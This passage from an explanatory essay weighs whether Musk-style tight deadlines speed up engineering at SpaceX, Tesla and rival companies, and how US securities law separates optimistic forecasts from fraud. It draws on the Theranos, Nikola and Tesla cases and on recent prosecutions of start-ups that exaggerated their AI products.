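The first row of results, for Falcon 1, appears to support tight deadlines, but the results for the two rockets announced in 2016 do not. In 2002 Musk said Falcon 1 would launch in November 2003, about 15 months later, according to Universe Magazine's *Chronicles of space promises*. It reached orbit nearly five years after that date, a relative slip of almost 4, but more than 16 years before Blue Origin reached orbit. Both rockets from 2016 were at least four years late in reaching orbit, and Blue Origin, which had made fewer public promises, got there 20 months before SpaceX. However, Starship is bigger than New Glenn and much harder to build, since SpaceX wants to reuse all of it and Blue Origin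 reuses only New Glenn's booster.

Several other differences could explain the gap in launches. Bezos funded Blue Origin by selling Amazon shares, so it could work for years without a paying customer. SpaceX had to reach orbit before its money ran out, and it would have faced that deadline even if Musk had made no public promises. After it succeeded, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion cargo contract. Blue Origin spent its early years on a small rocket for tourists and experiments, then attempted one far larger than the Falcon 9. According to Patel, Musk also reviews the slowest parts of SpaceX's engineering every week, hears directly from junior engineers and forbids them to prepare. A company could hold such reviews without announcing any dates.

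Blue Origin's history offers some evidence that urgency speeds up work. Dave Limp became chief executive at the end of 2023 with the aim of making the company move faster, and New Glenn flew about a year later. However, the rocket's development was already well advanced when he arrived.

SpaceX and Boeing are better matched in one respect, because NASA gave them the same deadline. In 2014 it hired both to carry astronauts to the space station by 2017, and Boeing first did so four years after SpaceX. According to The Space Review, a faulty clock kept Boeing's capsule from docking on its first test flight, and the next flight had thruster trouble. The shared official deadline can't explain the gap between the companies. Waymo and Tesla differ in at least as many ways as the rocket companies.

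Another explanation for SpaceX's speed is repetition. Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) compared 181 NASA missions with 22 from SpaceX. SpaceX's projects took 49.2 months on average and NASA's 82.3, according to Acquisition Talk's *SpaceX’s speed to market is fast and getting faster* (2022). Ansar and Flyvbjerg credit SpaceX's "platform" strategy of repeatedly improving one basic design instead of starting afresh. The work was not equally hard, since some of SpaceX's projects were upgrades to existing engines, while many of NASA's were one-off scientific instruments. But the platform explanation fits the Falcon 9 well, and NASA could use the same strategy without setting deadlines as tight as Musk's.

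### Counting the companies that failed

Blue Origin and SpaceX both survived, and most people who study bold companies start with survivors. Suppose 100 companies make bold promises and five succeed. A writer who interviews the five will hear about impossible deadlines every time, and may conclude that boldness made them succeed, even though the other 95 were just as bold.

Even the full hundred bold companies can't settle the question without cautious companies to compare them with. Suppose there were also 20 cautious companies, and three succeeded. Bold companies would then account for five of the eight successes, but their success rate would be only 5%, compared with 15% for the cautious ones.

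The airline experiment shows the size of this error. The best fifth of the students with stretch goals made an average of $953 million, more than six times the $149 million average for students with moderate goals. Someone who met only that top fifth would recommend stretch goals to everyone, but the other four-fifths averaged $120 million, less than the students with moderate goals.

People can make the same mistake about projects within one company. Universe Magazine concludes that Musk is often wrong about dates but "almost never wrong" about final outcomes, yet the same article describes the cancelled Red Dragon mission to Mars and the cancelled tourist flight around the Moon. Critics of goals can err in the other direction. Ordóñez and colleagues illustrate their argument with Enron, a disaster on Everest and other cases that are famous because they ended badly, so their experimental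 evidence is more persuasive. After Locke and Latham attacked their scholarship, Ordóñez and colleagues replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that goals are like a strong medicine, with real benefits and side effects.

### Costs to staff and quality

The most serious evidence of harm concerns injuries. Reuters's *At SpaceX, worker injuries soar in Elon Musk's rush to Mars* cites records of accidents at the company, including 29 workers with broken or dislocated bones, nine with head injuries and eight accidents that led to amputations. Current and former employees told Reuters that overtired and poorly trained staff routinely skipped safety procedures to meet Musk's deadlines.

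Totals like these are hard to interpret without the number of workers. In 2022, SpaceX's Starship site in Texas recorded 4.8 injuries per 100 workers, six times the average for the space industry. Some of that gap is probably due to the type of work, since people were welding huge steel tanks on what was partly a building site. The employees linked the injuries to the deadlines, but nobody has compared the site with a similar one on a slower schedule.

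Deadlines can harm quality when they draw attention away from everything else. Ordóñez and colleagues describe an experiment in which students proofread a paragraph with grammar and content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to fix both kinds than those told to correct only one kind. In the late 1960s, Ford managers had to produce the Pinto, a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000, in time for 1970. They signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car turned out to be prone to catching fire when hit from behind.

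Tesla's quality problems are harder to blame on deadlines. The company attributed its trouble in building the Model X to "hubris in adding far too much new technology", as Fortune (2016) reported, and Musk said the Model 3 was late partly because Tesla had tried to automate jobs that people find easy. These overambitious choices in the design and the factory caused delays regardless of the deadline.

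There is less evidence about burnout. Brogan said that one SpaceX colleague had worked 16-hour days for years and got more done than 11 people combined. He told this as a success, but most people who couldn't keep up such hours would have left, so stories from those who stayed make the hours look more bearable than they were. In August 2018, after the struggle to build the Model 3, Musk told the New York Times that he had been working up to 120 hours a week and that the year had been the most painful of his career. Gary and colleagues list burnout among the possible harms of stretch goals that still need research.

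Fast work also wastes hardware. Musk told Patel that two Starship boosters had exploded on the test stand and that one had destroyed the whole test site. Shotwell argues that a failure yields far more data than a perfect launch, which is a good reason to test early with nobody aboard. But she also told the Stanford students that every failure had cost SpaceX about half a billion dollars in losses or delay.

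Impatience can save money by ending a bad project early. SpaceX first planned to build Starship from carbon fibre, but its engineers struggled to make even a small section without wrinkles. Musk decided they would never get to Mars at that rate and switched to stainless steel, which was easier to weld and whose raw material cost about a fiftieth as much. He now thinks SpaceX should have started with steel. A more patient company might have spent years longer perfecting the carbon fibre.

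## Failed ventures and the legal line between optimism and fraud

A company can spend all its investors' money on a distant goal and fail without breaking any law. Hyperloop One, a Los Angeles start-up, wanted to send pods through tubes at 700 miles an hour, according to the trade notice *Hyperloop closes down* (2024). Its only trial with passengers, in 2020, reached 107 miles an hour (172 km/h), according to PierNext's *Realities and uncertainties of the hyperloop*. The company raised more than $450 million after 2014, according to McBride (2023), and closed at the end of 2023.

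Part of the gap came from the test track in the Nevada desert, which was only about 500 metres long. To reach a speed *v* at a steady acceleration *a*, a pod needs a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 700 miles an hour (313 metres a second) and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which seated passengers can tolerate, that is:

313² / (2 × 2) ≈ 24,500 metres

A hyperloop pod needs as much distance to stop as it does to reach full speed, so Hyperloop One would have had to build almost 50 kilometres of sealed tube to give passengers a single ride at full speed. SpaceX could sell launches on the Falcon 9 while it worked on a larger rocket, but nobody needed a small hyperloop. Hyperloop One switched from passengers to cargo in 2022 and still never won a contract to build a working system, according to CarSifu's *High-speed transportation firm Hyperloop One to shut down, says report* (2023).

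Hyperloop One left some intellectual property, which Silicon UK reported would go to DP World, the Dubai port operator that owned most of the company. It also showed that people could ride in a magnetically lifted pod inside a tube with most of the air pumped out, though many ordinary trains go faster than the pod did. The patents may still be useful to someone, but Zeleros, a Spanish company also developing a hyperloop, gave up on the technology at about the same time because it couldn't raise enough private money.

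Richard Branson, whose Virgin Group invested in 2017, was Hyperloop One's best-known promoter. *Richard Branson called Hyperloop One 'ridiculously exciting' five years ago* (Mollman, 2023) contrasts his enthusiasm with the company's closure. Investors who shared that enthusiasm lost money, but excitement is an opinion, and the company had published the speed of its passenger trial, so anyone could compare the 107 mph it reached with the goal of 700 mph.

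### Theranos and Nikola

The founders of Theranos and Nikola also had goals that their engineers had not reached, but they made false claims about what already existed. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. She told investors that the company's small analyser could already do this. The analyser could run only about a dozen tests, and Theranos did most of its testing on other companies' machines. Holmes also showed investors reports that Theranos had written itself but that carried the logos of drug companies such as Pfizer, as if those companies had endorsed the technology.

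Theranos also told investors that the US military was using its analysers in Afghanistan, which it never did, and that the company would take in more than $100 million in 2014. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, put its operating revenue that year at a little over $100,000. An honest forecast can be badly wrong, but this one was hard to defend as optimism when the company was also telling investors about military work that did not exist.

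In January 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, on four counts of defrauding investors. It acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. The judge sentenced her to 11 years and three months in prison. Another jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, on all 12 counts against him. An appeals court upheld both defendants' convictions in February 2025.

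Trevor Milton founded Nikola to build electric and hydrogen trucks. In December 2016 he unveiled a prototype and told the audience that it "fully functions", although it could not drive under its own power. In January 2018 the company published a video of the truck moving along a road. Staff had towed it to the top of a slope and let it roll down. When the investment firm Hindenburg Research revealed this in 2020, Nikola replied that it had never claimed the truck was driving under its own power. That may be literally true, but the law also covers half-truths, and most people who watch a video of a moving truck will assume that its engine works. Milton also claimed that Nikola was already producing cheap hydrogen, when it had produced none.

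A jury convicted Milton in October 2022 of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him on another count. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but he stayed free while he appealed. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before the appeal was over. The pardon also ended prosecutors' attempt to make him pay investors about $680 million in compensation. Nikola had filed for bankruptcy a month earlier, after delivering a few hundred trucks. Those trucks worked, but they did not make Milton's 2016 statement true, because its truth depended on what existed when he made it.

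### How US law treats a promise

American investors who think a company misled them usually sue under SEC Rule 10b-5. They have to show that the company made a false statement about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important, or misled them by leaving out such a fact. They must also show that the company did so knowingly or with extreme recklessness, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

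An invented robot maker illustrates how much depends on what the company knows:

| Statement | What the company knows | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Our robots pack boxes without human help" | Operators steer them remotely | False statement of present fact |
| "We expect to ship 1,000 robots next year" | Its own plan is to ship 50 | Forecast the company does not believe, which can be fraud |
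| "We expect to ship 1,000 robots next year" | Its plan is to ship 1,000, and it warns investors that the hands wear out | Lawful, even if it ships 50 |
| "Our robots will transform the way the world works" | Nothing that contradicts this | Puffery |

False statements about the present are the simplest to judge because a court can compare them with the facts at the time, while forecasts are harder because nobody can check them when they are made. The leading case involved Omnicare, a pharmacy company that told investors when it sold shares in 2005 that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later alleged that it had taken kickbacks. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a "sincere statement of pure opinion" is not an untrue statement of fact, even if it turns out to be wrong (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

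The Supreme Court (2015) held that even a statement of opinion can create liability in three ways. The speaker may not sincerely hold the opinion. The statement may contain a false fact, as in "we expect to ship 1,000 robots because our new factory is running" when the factory is empty. Or the speaker may leave out facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a chief executive who gives a delivery date without asking any engineer might be sincere, but investors would normally assume that engineers had been consulted.

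Puffery is praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A mission such as making life multiplanetary is probably puffery. A dated target is easier to score, but it also carries more legal risk for the company, because it gives investors something specific to rely on and so is harder to defend as puffery.

Congress gave companies further protection in 1995, with a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as projections of revenue and plans for products. The text is in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, and a nearly identical section covers suits under Rule 10b-5. A company can use the protection in either of two main ways:

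- It identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important things that could go wrong.
- The investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Recklessness is not enough.

U.S. securities law protects a forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Because the law says "or", several appeals courts have held that good warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker did not believe it. A company that warns that its robot's hands "may" fail, when they already fail every month, is likely to lose that protection. On an investor call, an executive can refer listeners to written warnings elsewhere. A forecast posted on social media with no warning attached is protected only if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew it was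 false.

The Act also usually prevents investors from demanding internal documents while a court decides whether the protection applies. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) calls this a major advantage because the cost of producing documents is often the main reason companies settle.

The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so it does not stop the SEC or a prosecutor. It also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so most start-ups, including Theranos, could not have used it even for honest forecasts.

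### Forecasts in a first share sale

Unless the SEC makes an exception by rule, the safe harbor does not cover statements "made in connection with an initial public offering", a company's first sale of shares to the public. Liability for a prospectus is also stricter than under Rule 10b-5. If the prospectus contains a false statement of material fact, buyers can generally recover their losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

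A company still has some protection for the forecasts in its prospectus. Under the Omnicare decision, which concerned this kind of document, a sincere opinion with a fair basis is safe. Judges also developed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine before the 1995 Act, under which specific warnings can make it unreasonable for investors to treat a forecast as a guarantee. An older SEC regulation, Rule 175, protects forecasts in filed documents if the company made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Puffery is no more actionable in a prospectus than elsewhere.

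SpaceX's prospectus gave a date of "as early as 2028" for its first orbital AI satellites. The 1995 Act does not protect that date, so if investors sued over it, SpaceX would have to rely on its risk factors under the older doctrine and on having had a reasonable basis for it. The Act would apply if Musk repeated the date on an investor call after the offering, with the usual warnings.

Rose writes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that companies selling shares for the first time do not publish projections because the legal risk is too great. The PSLRA's safe harbor, which limits liability for projections, excludes these offerings. Some companies avoided the exclusion by merging with a SPAC, a shell company whose shares were already listed. The law treated the deal as a merger, so they routinely published projections. Nikola went public this way in 2020. The SEC closed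 most of this route in 2024 by taking the safe harbor away from SPACs.

### Tesla's driving claims in court

Tesla's forecasts of driverless cars have been wrong for years, but investors who sued over them have not won. Customers and a regulator have brought separate cases about how Tesla described its cars.

| Who brought the case | Statements in dispute | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
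| Investors, over the Model 3 | Tesla would build 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 | Tesla won on appeal in January 2021 |
| Investors, in California | The safety, abilities and timing of its driving software, 2019 to 2023 | Tesla won on appeal in December 2025, and the judges refused to rehear the case |
| Investors, in Texas | The safety and progress of its robotaxis | Tesla asked for dismissal in April 2026 |
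| Customers, in California | Cars built since October 2016 have the hardware for full self-driving | Still pending, but customers lost the right to sue as a group in October 2026 and have asked for a rehearing |
| California's motor vehicle regulator | The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" | Tesla changed its marketing and kept its licences, but has sued to overturn the finding |

The Model 3 case concerned a factory rather than software, but it set a rule that helps Tesla in other cases. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) explains that the federal appeals court for the western states treated the production target as forward-looking even though it rested partly on assumptions about the present. Factory staff had told Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the court held that internal disagreement was not enough by itself.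 This makes a company's internal schedule less useful as evidence, because investors have to show that the executive knew the date was wrong, and he may have heard his engineers' doubts and honestly thought them too pessimistic.

The California suit over self-driving failed for similar reasons. The Ninth Circuit found in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not shown grounds for thinking Musk did not honestly believe them. On safety, the judges read Musk as comparing a driver who uses the software with one who does not, rather than claiming that the car was safer by itself. Tesla had also repeatedly warned that the technology might take longer than planned, which made an intent to deceive less likely. Musk had sold shares, but he sold them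 after bad news about the software had come out, and he needed money to buy Twitter.

The ruling does not establish that Musk believed his dates. The judges were deciding only whether the complaint was strong enough for the case to continue, and investors at that stage usually have no access to a company's internal documents. The lower court had given these investors a chance to rewrite their complaint, but they appealed instead, according to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*. The ruling is not binding precedent. It left open whether Tesla could use the 1995 Act's protection, because the Act excludes companies under certain recent fraud orders and Tesla had settled with the SEC in 2018.

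Electrek reported that the lower court had accepted Tesla's argument that some of the statements were "mere puffing". The appeals court did not rely on that argument. A finding of puffery would have been awkward for Tesla because it would mean that no reasonable investor should have relied on its chief executive's statements about an important product.

The Texas suit followed the launch of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla, Elon Musk sued by shareholders over Robotaxi claims* (2025) reports that shareholders accused Tesla and Musk of hiding a significant risk that the cars were dangerous. In their first public test, cars sped, braked suddenly and entered the wrong lane. In the latest step listed in Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California.

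Customers have a stronger claim in one respect, because Tesla's statement about the hardware was partly a claim of present fact about what is in the car and partly a forecast of what future software will need. The statement appeared on Tesla's website, and *Class Action Complaint* (2026), from a related suit filed in June, quotes Musk telling the press much the same in October 2016. Tesla has since conceded that one of the computers it installed cannot support unsupervised driving, so it will have trouble arguing that the statement was accurate for cars with that computer.

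The dispute so far has been about whether customers can sue together. In August 2025 a judge decided that thousands of Californian buyers could. She reasoned that almost everyone who spends thousands of dollars on a package would first read the description on the site that sells it (Tushnet, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). In October 2026 the appeals court disagreed, because the customers couldn't show that every buyer in the group had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The customers have asked the full court to reconsider, Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports. The October ruling doesn't address whether Tesla misled anyone, but if it stands, Tesla may never have to answer most of these claims, because few people will spend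 years in court over $8,000.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had an easier task, because it did not have to prove that Tesla intended to deceive anyone. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) lists the wording it objected to, including two product names and Tesla's description of a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's cars could not do this. An administrative judge found the marketing misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the finding but reduced the penalty, and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot".

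Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing in February 2026. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its driving software. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the company also asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the DMV's order, which it called "deeply flawed". The DMV obtained clearer wording for future buyers but no money for people who had already paid.

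### Start-ups that exaggerated their AI

Recent American cases over exaggerated AI claims resemble Theranos more than Tesla, because they mostly concern claims about what a product could already do. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app's AI could complete online purchases "without human intervention", except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the app automated effectively none of its purchases and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand.

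Presto Automation claimed that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for people to take orders. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders still required human help. Presto settled in January 2025 without paying a fine. The Federal Trade Commission brought a similar case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general writing.

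In some of these cases, AI was mainly a selling point for an older kind of fraud. The SEC accused Ilit Raz, the founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, of raising at least $21 million with false claims about its revenue and customers, including that it had more than 100 of them. Paul Roberts, who ran the advertising company Kubient, went to prison after admitting fraud over a tool that was meant to use AI to detect fake clicks on adverts. Kubient told investors in its first public share sale that the tool had succeeded in tests for customers, but staff had made up the results.

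None of these cases depended on a forecast of what AI would do. Nate's founder could have told investors that people were completing the purchases and that he hoped to automate them within two years. He would probably have raised less money, but prosecutors would have had little to charge him with if he had missed that deadline.

### Stricter liability or more forecasts

People who want stricter rules argue that the present ones protect whoever has the most information. A chief executive knows what the engineers think, while investors who sue must describe his state of mind in detail before they can see any internal emails. Read literally, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 lets a company protect a forecast its chief executive did not believe by attaching good warnings. Such a forecast seems to give investors little useful information.

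The main argument on the other side is that courts judge a forecast after they know it failed. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 companies miss important targets and 10 of them lied. A strict rule that catches eight of the liars but wrongly punishes 10% of the 90 honest companies punishes nine honest companies, more than half the total. A lenient rule might wrongly punish only one honest company but catch only three liars. Any hard field in which most projects are late will have many more honest failures than lies, so even a small rate of wrongful punishment matters.

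Honest companies may respond to a strict rule by saying less. The best evidence comes from initial public offerings, where companies have no safe harbor and, as Rose observes, leave out their projections. But even without that protection, SpaceX gave dates for its nearer plans, and investors lost little when it left out a date for Mars, since Musk's earlier dates had proved unreliable.

An earlier dispute is weaker evidence than it looks of how a stricter rule affects companies' forecasts. In 2004 an appeals court made it harder for companies to win dismissal by pointing to their warnings, and some commentators feared that companies would publish fewer forecasts. About two years later, an article from the law firm Paul, Weiss reported that the safe harbor had survived. Its author had expected courts to read the ruling narrowly. If they did, companies never faced the stricter rule long enough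 to show whether they would publish less.

There is even less evidence that liability deters difficult projects. Hyperloop One attempted something extremely hard, failed completely, and faced no legal penalty for it. Theranos and Nikola would have faced no charges if they had attempted the same technology and described its condition accurately. They might have raised less money, but that would hardly have hurt investors. The business lobby has a better point about legal costs. The US Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla against its customers partly because class actions are expensive even when they have no merit, and a small company can't absorb those costs as easily as Tesla can.

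The SEC is moving towards lighter rules. In February 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested protecting companies from some shareholder suits over news that was already public (Corso, 2026, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*). In May the agency proposed letting newly listed companies disclose less for longer. *The "On-Ramp" Gets Longer* (2026), from a law firm that represents investors, argues that this conflicts with the SEC's stated aim of protecting them. Milton's pardon may also weaken deterrence, since penalties matter less to founders who think they might escape them.

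The case for strictness is much stronger for present facts than for forecasts, so one option is to require companies to disclose more present facts. A company that announces a sales date for its robots could be required to publish how many hours the robots currently work and which earlier dates it missed, while remaining free to make optimistic forecasts. Some of those figures would help its competitors, and companies would argue over how to count an hour of work, but it would be much easier to prove that a figure was false than that a forecast was made in bad faith.
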